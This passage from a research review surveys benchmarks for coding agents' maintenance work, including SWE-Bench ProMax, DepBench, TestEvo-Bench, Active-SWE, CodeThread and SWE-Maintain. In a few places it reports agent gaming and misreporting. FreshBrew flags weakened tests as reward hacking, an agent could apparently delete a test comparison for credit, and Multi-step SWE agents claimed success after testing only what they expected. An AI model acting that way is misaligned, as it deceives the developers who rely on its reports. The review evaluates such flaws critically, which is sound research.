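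These correlations don't prove that erosion is harmless. Eight checkpoints is a short history for a program, and a model that can read 3,000 lines at once may cope with a 240-line function that would slow a person down. The small positive correlation with cost is consistent with eroded code taking more work to change. A simple correlation can also hide an effect, for example if the problems that lead to large functions happen to have easier tests. A stronger test would ask agents to make the same change to two versions of a program that behave identically but differ in structure.

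## Benchmarks for refactoring, test updates and unreported bugs

Benchmarks that require each task to make a failing test pass tend to leave out refactoring and other maintenance that doesn't change behaviour. SWE-Maintain, the benchmark in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, covers several kinds of maintenance but excludes pure refactorings, dependency-only updates, and changes that affect only documentation or formatting.

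Several newer benchmarks score this work in other ways. Their best results range from 77.5% for writing tests to 4.7% for finding bugs across whole codebases. Agents do moderately well when the task specifies what to change and badly when they have to work that out themselves. The scoring methods have flaws, some of which affect the results a lot.

### SWE-Bench ProMax: refactorings that tests can detect

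Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Bench ProMax* from refactorings in which the developers also changed the tests. They collected commits from after January 2025 whose messages contain "refactor" but not "bug fix". Experts, helped by language models, then dropped the small tasks, wrote a full description of each remaining one, and removed tests that were too narrow or too broad. This left 170 tasks out of 29,782 candidates. The tasks come from 70 projects in seven languages, and the developers changed an average of 11.5 source files and 262 lines per task. As in SWE-bench, the agent has to pass every test.

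One task comes from Betaflight, flight-control software for drones. Its motor settings include a field called `motorPwmProtocol`, which also covers digital protocols that don't use PWM, an older way of signalling to a motor. The agent has to rename this field and two similar ones throughout the project. The developers' commit changed 62 files. The motors should behave as before, but a test that uses one of the new names can't compile until the agent has made the change.

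This method only captures refactorings that change something tests refer to, such as a name or a function's inputs. If a developer splits a 240-line function into helpers without changing its interface, the existing tests need no changes, and the commit never enters the benchmark. SWE-Bench ProMax therefore misses much of the refactoring that would reverse the decay seen in SlopCodeBench.

GPT-5.2 had the best result in August 2026, scoring 41.2% in the OpenHands harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 38.8%, and the open-weight models GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 both reached 36.5%. GPT-5.2 scored only 21.8% in a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent. Stronger models were already available, so current agents would probably do better.

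Agents often changed too few files. In the largest tenth of the tasks, developers changed more than about 20 files, while the corresponding figure for the two models Shi and colleagues examined was about 10. The agents often edited the central code correctly but missed other code that depended on it.

Many of the tasks in SWE-Bench ProMax combine refactoring with other changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 43.5% of them as including new features and 41.2% as including bug fixes. One task adds hour-level scheduling to PlantUML's Gantt charts, which previously handled only whole days. *SWE-Refactor* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of Java refactorings, objects to such mixtures because they make it unclear which changes the model should make. The detailed descriptions in SWE-Bench ProMax answer much of that objection. But an agent may still fail a task because of the new feature rather than the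 restructuring, so its score doesn't measure refactoring alone.

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses the project's test suite to check that the code still works and a set of rules to check its structure. This method doesn't depend on changed tests. Each rule describes a pattern that should either disappear or appear. In one task, the developers replaced a general helper, `useStoreSelector`, with specific functions such as `useSettingStore`. One rule checks for leftover calls to the old helper, and another accepts any replacement named `use...Store`.

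With detailed instructions, the best agent scored 69.6% on CodeTaste's 100 large refactorings. This score isn't directly comparable with a resolve rate because it also measures how closely a patch matches the intended refactoring.

### Needle in the Repo: working code that fails a design check

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also checks structure, but on small edits. It contains 21 small C++ projects, each designed to test one aspect of maintainability, such as whether an agent reuses existing code or keeps unrelated jobs apart. Ten cases consist of a single change, and the other 11 have several steps that build on each other. The instructions describe the required behaviour and don't mention design. A solution must pass both the hidden functional tests and a hidden structural check.

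In the first case, the agent extends a function called `add` in three steps. It has to handle `int`, then `float` and `double`, and finally `long long`. Two ways of doing this, shortened here to two types, are:

```cpp
// Separate functions: fails the structural check
int add(int x, int y) { return x + y; }
double add(double x, double y) { return x + y; }

// One general definition: passes
template <typename T>
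T add(T x, T y) { return x + y; }
```

Of the 23 combinations of model and setup, 17 wrote a separate function for each type. Their code passed every functional test but failed the structural check, which requires a general definition and allows at most one function for a specific type. Zhu and colleagues argue that separate functions make the code harder to extend, because each new type needs another copy.

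The check can probably reject a sound design too. Suppose an agent puts the addition in one general template and adds four one-line functions that call it, one for each supported type. The logic is still in one place, and the four functions make the supported types explicit. The template alone would also accept two text strings and join them, which may be wrong for the project. The more careful version would still fail the published rule because it has four type-specific functions. Even copying the addition into each function is defensible when it is one line that will rarely change.

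Other checks search the code for particular words. In one case, the agent adds support for filters such as `status=open, priority=3` to a project that already has code for parsing and validating filters. A good solution calls that existing code. To detect a duplicate parser, the check fails any solution in which it finds `std::stoi` or `std::isdigit`, two standard functions for handling numbers. Judging by the published excerpt, a comment that mentions either function could cause a failure, while a duplicate parser that uses a different function would pass this part of the check.

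Zhu and colleagues describe these searches as project-specific signals rather than general measures of quality. They tested each check on intended solutions, typical shortcuts and near misses, but this can't show whether a check would accept a good design they did not anticipate. A blind review of the rejected solutions, like METR's review of SWE-bench patches, would better show how often the checks reject good designs.

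The best agents, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, passed 12 of the 21 cases (57.1%) in March 2026. The average was 36.2%. Agents could read the projects but not compile or run anything, so they would probably do better in normal use.

Of 483 attempts, 64 passed the functional tests and failed only on structure. By that count, about 27% of the working solutions had a design the researchers considered poor. However, the paper's case-by-case inventory adds up to only 32 such attempts, which would make the share about 15%. The `add` case also accounts for 17 of the 64, so one debatable check has a large effect on the total. The benchmark gives convincing examples of working code with avoidable design problems, but not a reliable estimate of how common they are.

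### Upgrading a library

Bots such as Dependabot can change a library's version number and open a pull request, but someone still has to repair the project's code if the new version is incompatible. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) turned 203 of these pull requests into DepBench, a benchmark covering JavaScript, Java, Go, Rust and Python projects.

To confirm that the upgrade really caused the problem, the researchers split each pull request into the version change, the repair and the new tests. They then ran four combinations and kept a task only if all of them gave the right result:

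| State of the project | Required result |
|---|---|
| Original code | pass |
| Upgrade and new tests, without the repair | fail |
| Upgrade, repair and new tests | pass |
| Repair and new tests, without the upgrade | fail |

The last row ensures that an agent can't pass by editing the code and leaving the old version of the library in place.

In one example, the project js-wacz upgrades `glob`, a library that finds files by name, from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The project's code calls `glob.sync(path)`, but with the new version it has to import and call `globSync` instead. The bot changed the version number, and a developer fixed the import, the call and the test. An agent in DepBench receives only the upgrade instruction, so it has to find out from the library or its documentation that the function has changed.

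In August 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%) in Copilot CLI, 99 in Codex and 70 in Claude Code. As in SWE-Bench ProMax, agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others. Luo and colleagues gave agents a short guide that told them to consult the migration documentation, update the affected code throughout the project and test the result. The guide raised the number of completed tasks by 15.0% in Copilot CLI and 6.1% in Codex, so part of the problem seems to be how agents approach the task.

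Every task needed a human repair, so these scores don't apply to upgrades in general, many of which need none. The benchmark also can't detect problems that its tests miss. Luo and colleagues mention an automated upgrade at Spotify in September 2026 that passed the existing safety checks but failed after deployment and affected users.

Agents can also pass by weakening the tests. *FreshBrew* (2025) evaluates agents on moving projects from Java 8 to newer versions. It treats a drop of more than 5% in test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the check without doing the work.

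### TestEvo-Bench: keeping tests in step with the code

Tests also need maintenance when a program's behaviour changes. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) draws its tasks from commits in the histories of Java projects where developers changed the code and its tests within 12 hours of each other. It has 746 tasks for writing new tests and 509 for updating existing ones. It excludes refactorings and edits to tests that were still passing, such as typo fixes.

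A new test must fail on the old version of the code and pass on the new one, a rule similar to FrontierCode's.

An example comes from jcasbin, a library for access control. Its function `hasEval` reports whether a rule contains a call to `eval`. The old code recognised such a call only if it made up the whole rule, and the new code finds it anywhere in the text. The developers' test contains three checks:

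| Rule text | Correct answer | Old code's answer | New code's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `eval(test)` | yes | yes | yes |
| `r_act == p_act && eval(p_sub_rule)` | yes | no | yes |
| `evaltest` | no | no | no |

Only the middle row's result differs between the two versions. If an agent wrote a test using just the other two rows, the test would pass on both versions, and the benchmark would count it as redundant. Such a test might still be useful, but it wouldn't fail if a later edit restored the old behaviour.

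In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI each succeeded on 77.5% of the new tests. Another 19.9% of each agent's tests were redundant, meaning that they passed but did not capture what had changed. Success was lower on more recent tasks, possibly because the models had seen some of the older projects in training.

The best score for updating tests was 74.6%, but the rule here is weaker, since an updated test only has to pass on the new code. In the bot-trading project bxbot, for instance, the developers added a date field to a status message, which broke a test that compared the whole message with an expected text. A good update adds the date to the expected text, but an agent that deleted the comparison would apparently get the same credit.

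Wang and colleagues do report two other measures that could reveal this, coverage and the mutation score (the share of small, deliberately introduced faults that the tests catch). The passing updates had mutation scores of about 45%, but these scores don't affect the success rate.

Cost could also keep agents from doing this work routinely. A limit of $1 per task would have cut Claude Code's success rate by more than a third for both new and updated tests.

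### Active-SWE: fixing bugs without a report

*Active-SWE* (Li, Deng et al., 2026) starts with ordinary bug-fix pull requests and removes the issue that describes the bug. The agent receives a list of files to review, which are those the developers' fix changed, and an instruction to find and fix high-impact bugs. The prompt also lists types of bug to look for and tells the agent not to stop after finding one. The full collection has 1,663 tasks in eight languages, and the main results cover 400 of them.

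The missing-event bug in the calendar library shows why this is difficult. An agent would see the file containing `events_in_month`, but nothing would mention 31 January. The condition `first <= e.date < last` isn't wrong in itself, since programmers often exclude the end of a range on purpose. To recognise the bug, the agent would have to notice that the rest of the library passes the last day of the month as `last`, rather than the first day of the next month.

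The first score uses hidden tests for the recorded bug, as SWE-bench does. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in August 2026, at 20.0%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 18.5%. On a subset of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 59% with the issue report and 26% without it.

A second score gives credit for other bugs. The agent writes a test for each bug it fixes, and the test must fail on the original code and pass on the patched code. A language model then judges whether the bug is real and whether the test reproduces it. In 75.0% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 met these conditions for every bug it fixed. GPT-5.5 did so in 65.5%.

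Human experts found that only 48.0% of Claude's confirmed bugs, and 9.6% of GPT-5.5's, matched the recorded ones. A score that counts only recorded bugs therefore misses many of the bugs the agents find. A score that also counts other confirmed bugs may be too generous, because almost any deliberate change in behaviour can produce a test that fails before the change and passes after it, so the result depends on the judge's opinion of what counts as a bug. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, human experts reached almost the same overall rate as the judge, which is reassuring. However, the projects' maintainers never confirmed that they wanted these fixes.

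The list of files also reveals a lot about where the bugs are. GLM-5.2 resolved 15.0% of a sample of tasks with the original list, 10.0% when the researchers added 20 other files, and 2.5% when it had to review every source file. Breaking the search into parts helped. In two small projects with ten recorded bugs each, GLM-5.2 fixed none when it reviewed the whole project at once, but fixed two in one project and one in the other when it reviewed a few files at a time.

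### SWE-sweep: searching whole projects

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 30 November 2026) removed the list of files. For each of 100 projects, the researchers looked for a past version with as many bugs as possible that developers later fixed. The agent must find and repair as many of these bugs as it can. There are 4,068 in total, and the researchers kept only those that three language models agreed an agent could recognise from the project's own code and documentation.

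GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 4.7% of them, and Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.3%. Lieret and colleagues then gave two models more information on 20 of the projects:

| Information about the bugs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Exact lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Original issue reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |

The issue reports helped far more than the exact lines did. Knowing where a bug is apparently isn't enough if the agent can't tell what the code should do. Handling many bugs at once also made the task harder. When Sol received the exact lines and worked on each bug in a separate run, it fixed 39.2%, still only about half the share it fixed with the issue reports.

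The 4.7% understates how useful the agents' searches were, because the benchmark doesn't count real bugs that nobody had recorded. It also counts a fix only if all the project's original tests still pass, so a single regression appears to disqualify every fix the agent made in that project.

There is also no human score for comparison. Developers had left the faulty lines unchanged for a median of 481 days before the version that agents received, and they fixed the bugs a median of 293 days after it. They had evidently missed the bugs for a long time, although they weren't necessarily looking for them.

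### Whether agents would do this work unasked

All of these benchmarks score agents only on work they were told to do, except for the design checks in Needle in the Repo. Those checks show how an agent structures code by default, but only within a requested change. An agent would get no extra credit for cleaning up a neighbouring function or reporting a bug it noticed.

The success rate on TestEvo-Bench shows that agents can usually write a suitable test when asked, but it doesn't show whether they would notice that one was missing. Low scores are somewhat more informative, because an agent that finds few bugs when told to search for them probably won't find many while building a feature. It might still notice a bug in the code it is editing, since agents in Active-SWE did better when they had only a few files to review.

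CodeTaste has a second set of tests that comes closer to unrequested work. The agent gets a general area to improve, described in about 38 characters, instead of detailed instructions averaging 1,921 characters. The best score from a direct attempt fell to 7.9%, by GPT-5.2. The best score rose to 20.6% when agents first proposed several refactorings and the researchers selected the one closest to the developers' choice.

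Thillen and colleagues found that agents tended to make small, insufficient changes unless the prompt told them to plan. But the rules measure agreement with what the developers did, and a project with a lot of technical debt usually has many places worth improving. An agent that made a different but equally useful change could score close to zero.

SlopCodeBench provides more direct evidence. Its agents received only feature requests, and duplication accumulated in their code. But the standard prompt gave them no reason to clean up the code, so it is hard to know what they would have done with more freedom.

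Unrelated edits can interfere with later tasks, as they did in one ChainSWE case, so more unrequested work wouldn't always be an improvement. Many maintainers would rather have an agent mention a problem and leave the code alone, but none of these benchmarks rewards that. A better test would give agents ordinary feature requests in projects with known bugs or duplicated code nearby, and record whether they fix the problem, report it or ignore it.

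## CodeThread and SWE-Maintain: is agent code harder to build on?

In two benchmarks, CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, coding agents do about 5 percentage points worse on average when they build on an agent's earlier code than when they build on developers' code. Much of this gap seems to come from behaviour that the earlier agent broke or never delivered. Neither benchmark gives strong evidence that agent code is harder to change when it works correctly.

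### Why the later task has to stay the same

To tell whether an agent's earlier code makes later tasks harder, researchers need a comparison like ChainSWE's. The same agent attempts the same later task, with the same tests, on developers' code and on an agent's code. Any difference in results must then come from the earlier code or from chance.

Agents in ChainSWE resolved far fewer bugs on their own code, but a lower score can have several causes. In the calendar library, an agent's first patch could make trouble for the next task in three ways:

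- It fails its own hidden tests and nobody repairs it, so the next task starts with an inherited test failure.
- It works, but the agent has copied the date logic into five files, and the next change has to alter all five. This is code debt, meaning technical debt in the code's structure.
- It passes every test but is wrong in a case that no test covers. The `day == 31` patch is an example, since it still loses events on 30 April.

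These problems also need different remedies. Running the old tests after every change would expose an inherited failure, but not the copied logic or the missing April events.

### CodeThread: rewriting functions that already exist

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, turn an ordinary benchmark task into two connected tasks:

1. They take the project as it stood before the developers resolved an issue and delete the bodies of the functions involved, leaving the functions' names and inputs.
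2. A language model writes a description of the missing code, and an agent rewrites the functions from it.
3. The agent tries to resolve the original issue twice, once in its rewritten version and once in the developers' version. The issue text and the tests are the same both times.

The rewritten version has to pass all the tests of existing behaviour and still fail all the tests for the issue. In the calendar example, the agent's version of `events_in_month` would have to include an event on 15 January and exclude one on 1 February, but still miss one on 31 January. If the agent wrote `<=` straight away, there would be nothing left to fix, and the researchers would drop the task for that model. This rule keeps the comparison fair, but it also removes cases where the agent wrote better code than the developers had. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the selection, but found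 that these early successes were often incidental.

CodeThread's descriptions leave the agent little room for design. For example, the description of one function in astropy, an astronomy library, lists the inputs, the errors to raise, the edge cases and four implementation steps. CodeThread therefore mostly tests differences inside functions, not how an agent would organise its own program.

### How much worse agents did on agent code

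The researchers prepared 1,377 tasks from 78 projects, drawn from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and FeatBench, a benchmark of new features. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each model built on functions it had rewritten itself.

The main comparison uses only the 406 tasks for which all four models produced a valid rewrite. The table gives the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when a model worked on its own code instead of the developers':

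| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. They did better in three and equally well in one. Some of these differences mean very little. On FeatBench, Claude's gain of 6.2 points comes from one task, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points comes from two.

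GPT-5's result on SWE-Bench Pro is harder to dismiss because it covers 259 tasks. Patel and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had less room to fall, since it resolved only 39.0% of these tasks on the developers' code. This explanation isn't very convincing, because 39.0% still leaves plenty of room, and GLM 4.7 fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. GPT-5's rewritten functions may have been closer to the originals in the ways that mattered.

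The researchers also report fuller results that include tasks only some of the models could attempt. When these are combined, the resolve rate is about 53% on developers' code and 48% on agent code. The rate drops by about 3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the changes are larger.

Each model had only one attempt at each version, so many individual differences are due to chance. Models succeeded only on the developers' version in about 292 cases and only on the agent's version in about 162. If authorship made no difference, these two numbers should be roughly equal, and the gap is too large to plausibly be chance.

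The average loss across the four models was 8.2 points when the follow-up task was refactoring, 6.3 when it was a new feature and 4.1 when it was a bug fix.

### Changed error handling predicted failure better than complexity

To find out what was wrong with the agents' code, Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which a model succeeded on only one of the two versions. They used logistic regression to estimate how several factors changed the odds that the model succeeded on the developers' version and failed on the agent's.

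The researchers compared four static measures of the code after the rewrite and again after the follow-up change: cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume, lines of code and cognitive complexity (a count that penalises nested branches). None of the four measures of the rewritten code predicted where the model would fail. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. For cyclomatic complexity, for example, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 1.61, where 1 means no effect.

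The number of lines after the follow-up change was the only static measure with a detectable relationship to failure. Models were more likely to fail on the agent's version when the code was longer after their follow-up change there than after their follow-up change to the developers' version. But the line count reflects the failed attempt as much as the starting code, since a struggling agent may write more.

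A better predictor was whether the rewritten function checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the original. Such a difference raised the odds of failing only on the agent's version by a factor of 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, identified these differences. The researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 48 on whether the difference was of this kind. A second model's labels gave a similar factor of 1.70.

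The calendar library shows how small such a difference can be:

```python
# Developers' version
return [e for e in events if first <= e.date < last]

# Agent's version
return [e for e in events if e.date and first <= e.date < last]
```

If an event has no date, the developers' version stops with an error, while the agent's version silently leaves the event out. Both pass the existing tests, and their complexity scores are almost the same. The difference shows up only if a later test expects the error.

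Some of the real cases are more clearly mistakes:

- In a Go project, the original function stored the time of the latest heartbeat, a regular signal that a program is still running. The agent's version returned without storing it, so the follow-up feature reported an empty date.
- In a TypeScript project, the agent added a property that can disable a menu option. Clicking the option no longer opened its dialog box, and all nine follow-up tests failed.
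- In a C program, the original function reported failure to its caller when an operation went wrong. For certain error messages, the agent's version printed the error and carried on.

A maintainer would probably call these bugs rather than code that is hard to change. They existed before the follow-up task began, but no test had covered them.

Such differences explain only some of the failures. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4 Pro to trace 262 cases in which the agent's rewrite differed in substance from the original and the model attempting the follow-up failed only on the agent's version. The difference was still fully present after the follow-up in 86% of these cases, but it led directly to a failing test in only 54, or 20.6%. Nobody identified why most of the others failed, and some surely failed by chance. Chance should produce about as many failures on one version as on the other,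 so it is better to compare the 54 cases with the net difference of about 130 between the two versions than with all 262. Differences in behaviour could therefore account for a substantial part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

### SWE-Maintain: the same changes from two histories

In CodeThread, agents recreate old functions, which is unusual work. SWE-Maintain, the benchmark in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, uses 100 real sequences of changes from 50 Python projects. Each sequence has three changes in their original order. The changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in one file, and most are bug fixes, new features or changes in behaviour.

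An agent works through each sequence of changes by building on its own earlier code, starting a new session for every change. For the second and third changes, it also attempts the same task on code containing the developers' earlier patches. The researchers tested five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

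Before using a sequence, the researchers applied the developers' patches in order and checked that the tests for earlier changes kept passing. They retired a few tests because developers had later deliberately changed the behaviour being tested. If an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the agent's code is therefore the likely cause.

The first change in each sequence also serves as a control, because both runs start from identical code. On that change, the run that later builds on the agent's own changes did 1.8 points better, so the losses on later changes don't come from an unlucky set of runs.

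On those later changes, the share of new tasks that agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the drop was 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%.

The average loss of new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. It might grow further in a longer series, but three changes are too few to tell. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) follows agents through 5 to 15 dependent steps on one codebase and reports that they often pass single steps but rarely complete whole tasks. In many failed runs, the agent stopped too soon and claimed success after testing only what it expected the code to do, which is one way a failure can reach the next task unnoticed.

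### Inherited test failures against code debt

In 1,349 of the 1,996 pairs, or about two-thirds, the code the agent had left already failed tests for earlier changes. The researchers separated these from the pairs in which all the earlier tests passed:

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | Difference in new tasks solved | All tests pass, developers' code | All tests pass, agent's code | Difference |
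|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests, next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Where the earlier code failed tests, only 1.9% of attempts ended with all tests passing. Part of this drop is automatic, because an old failure counts against the new attempt unless the agent repairs it. But the agents' success rate on the new tasks themselves was also 7.6 percentage points lower. Pairs with inherited failures account for about nine-tenths of all the new tasks lost.

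One example comes from unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes. The first task was to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removed the line endings when it split the string into lines, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings. The agent found its earlier code, copied the same approach and failed again. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' patch instead.

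Some inherited failures don't come from bad code. In 28% of these pairs, the agent had produced no valid patch for the preceding change, so the project was missing a feature or a fix. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function inputs, which may only mean that the agent chose a different interface from the developers. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Even in that group, agents' success rate on new tasks was 4.4 percentage points lower on their own code, so differences in interfaces can't explain the whole loss.

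The disadvantage disappears in the last row of the table. With 28 pairs removed because the next task was already solved or couldn't be checked, agents finished with all tests passing slightly more often on their own code (+2.7 points, 95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). The researchers conclude that the debt agents leave lies mainly in failing tests, and that agent code that passes its earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code.

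The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. For the +2.7 result, an attempt had to succeed at the new task and keep the earlier tests passing. For the new task alone, the difference is −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a small disadvantage is still possible.

The high share of inherited failures also depends on the models and the benchmark's rules. Even the best combination solved only 53% of the first tasks, so nearly half of its second tasks started from code that failed a test. Stronger models would presumably leave fewer failures. The benchmark carries every change forward, including failed ones, and never shows the agent the hidden tests. In most real projects, developers add tests along with their changes, so a later agent could run them and see what was broken. A maintainer might also have rejected the faulty change. SWE-Maintain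 is therefore closer to a project where an agent works unattended than to one where its changes are reviewed.

The researchers advise practitioners to keep the earlier tests and run them after every change, which takes little effort and follows directly from the results. They also say that protecting later maintenance doesn't require reviewing agent code for style or structural drift. The study is too limited to support that claim, because it covers three small changes in projects with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. Poor structure has little chance to cause problems over so few changes and in so little code.

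### How the two results fit together

CodeThread shows a loss of about 5 points even though the agents' code passes its existing tests, while SWE-Maintain shows no clear loss once the earlier tests pass. The results probably reflect a real difference between the benchmarks, but it may be only a few points. SWE-Maintain's result for new tasks alone, the closer match to CodeThread's resolve rate, is consistent with a loss of up to 3.8 points. A rough 95% range for CodeThread's average loss is 3.5 to 6.7 points, and the true range is wider because the same tasks appear under several models.

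Behaviour that no test covers could explain much of both results. In SWE-Maintain, the tests catch many of the agents' mistakes, and the affected pairs go into the group with inherited failures. In CodeThread, the old tests missed some mistakes of the same kind, such as the unsaved heartbeat. If a test had covered the heartbeat, CodeThread would have rejected that rewrite before the follow-up task began. On this view, agents have trouble in both benchmarks because earlier behaviour is missing or wrong, and the benchmarks differ in whether the tests detected the problem.

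Agents also have more chances to lose existing behaviour in CodeThread, because they replace whole functions, including code for unusual cases that developers learned to handle over the years. In SWE-Maintain, they edit working functions and can leave most of the existing checks alone. Ordinary maintenance is closer to SWE-Maintain in this respect, so CodeThread's figure may be too high for small edits. It may be more accurate for module rewrites.

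The size of the earlier change and its connection to the next task probably matter too. CodeThread's follow-up tasks are built around the functions the agent has rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later changes are functionally independent of the earlier ones, and about 39% don't touch any file that the developers' earlier patches changed. Agent code that is awkward to work with would hardly affect many of these later tasks, so SWE-Maintain could miss some code debt.

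An agent's earlier work can also help with the next task. Among the SWE-Maintain pairs that passed all earlier tests, agents were more likely to benefit from their own code if they had already changed functions that the next task needed. When both attempts succeeded, this overlap was also associated with lower token use (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The analysis is exploratory and relies on only 53 cases where the agent succeeded only on its own code. Still, this benefit could offset some of the effect of code debt in the average, whereas CodeThread excludes rewrites that already solve the next issue.

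Finally, both benchmarks score later work with tests that mostly come from the developers' own history. In the calendar example, leaving out the undated event may be sensible, but it would still fail a later test that expects an error. CodeThread's issue descriptions were also written about the developers' code, and a model that remembers the real fix from its training would find it easier to apply to that code than to an agent's. OpenAI had found both memorised answers and overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, which supplies about a third of CodeThread's tasks.

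A case from SWE-Maintain shows that it can be hard to tell a weak design from a mismatch with the developers' code. In parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, the first task was to support Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file. The agent changed only the places that the task used, and its code passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests crashed on the agent's version.

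This could count as code debt because the developers' fix was more general, but a programmer adding the new code to the agent's version would have seen the crash immediately and corrected it. It is also unclear how the later code got into the agent's version, because the paper says the benchmark leaves out commits between the selected changes.

### The same program in cleaner and messier versions

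Neither benchmark varies structure alone, because agents' code can differ from developers' code in what it does as well as how it is organised. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) comes closer to isolating structure. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which sells the code-analysis tool SonarQube, and they define a program's cleanliness by its number of SonarQube warnings.

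The study used six pairs of programs, each made up of a clean version and a messy version. For three pairs, an agent made clean code messier by copying logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, an agent cleaned up messy code. Tests checked that the behaviour stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total.

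The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones, so cleanliness made almost no difference to success. But on cleaner code, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The saving came mainly from tasks that involved several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens. Tasks centred on one very complex function or class showed no saving. Splitting such code into helpers can make the relevant code easier to find, but it can also leave the agent with more places to read. In commons-bcel, a Java library, the clean-up replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call named helpers, and the agent read 35% fewer tokens on one task. In another project, the clean-up left the main logic unchanged and added helpers around it, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

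The results behind these averages varied a lot. Excluding six control tasks, the cleaner version used fewer input tokens on 16 tasks and more on 11. Among ten identical runs, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. Test scores were also very high on both versions, so harder tasks might have shown a difference in success.

Even so, the result fits SlopCodeBench, where structural erosion barely predicted whether the next step would succeed but correlated slightly with a higher cost for that step. It also fits CodeThread's finding that static measures of the rewritten code didn't predict failure. An agent can apparently work around untidy code at some extra expense, at least for one task, but it has more trouble with code that does the wrong thing, especially when no test reveals the error.

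### Developers extending AI-assisted code

Agents can search thousands of lines in seconds, so code that they can easily work on may still be difficult for people. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain don't test this, because an agent does all the later work in both. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues studied people. They had published their plan in advance as *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024).

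The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and ran in two phases. In the first, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 new participants one of these solutions to extend without AI. Forty received AI-assisted code and 35 received code written without AI.

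| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min |
| Mean CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a maintainability score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. None of the differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the experiment can't rule out an important effect in either direction.

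The study was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. With 75, the chance was about 57%, or about 17% for a small difference. The times are also noisy because about half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on participants' estimates of how long they had worked.

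The structure of the code did differ in some ways. Participants made an already complex function worse in 55% of the solutions based on AI-assisted code, often by adding another branch to the search function, compared with 31% of the solutions based on code written without AI. They also removed complex functions more often from AI-assisted code, in 20% of solutions compared with 9%. Code written without AI more often led to functions that pass around many simple values, which CodeHealth also counts as a problem. These differences nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

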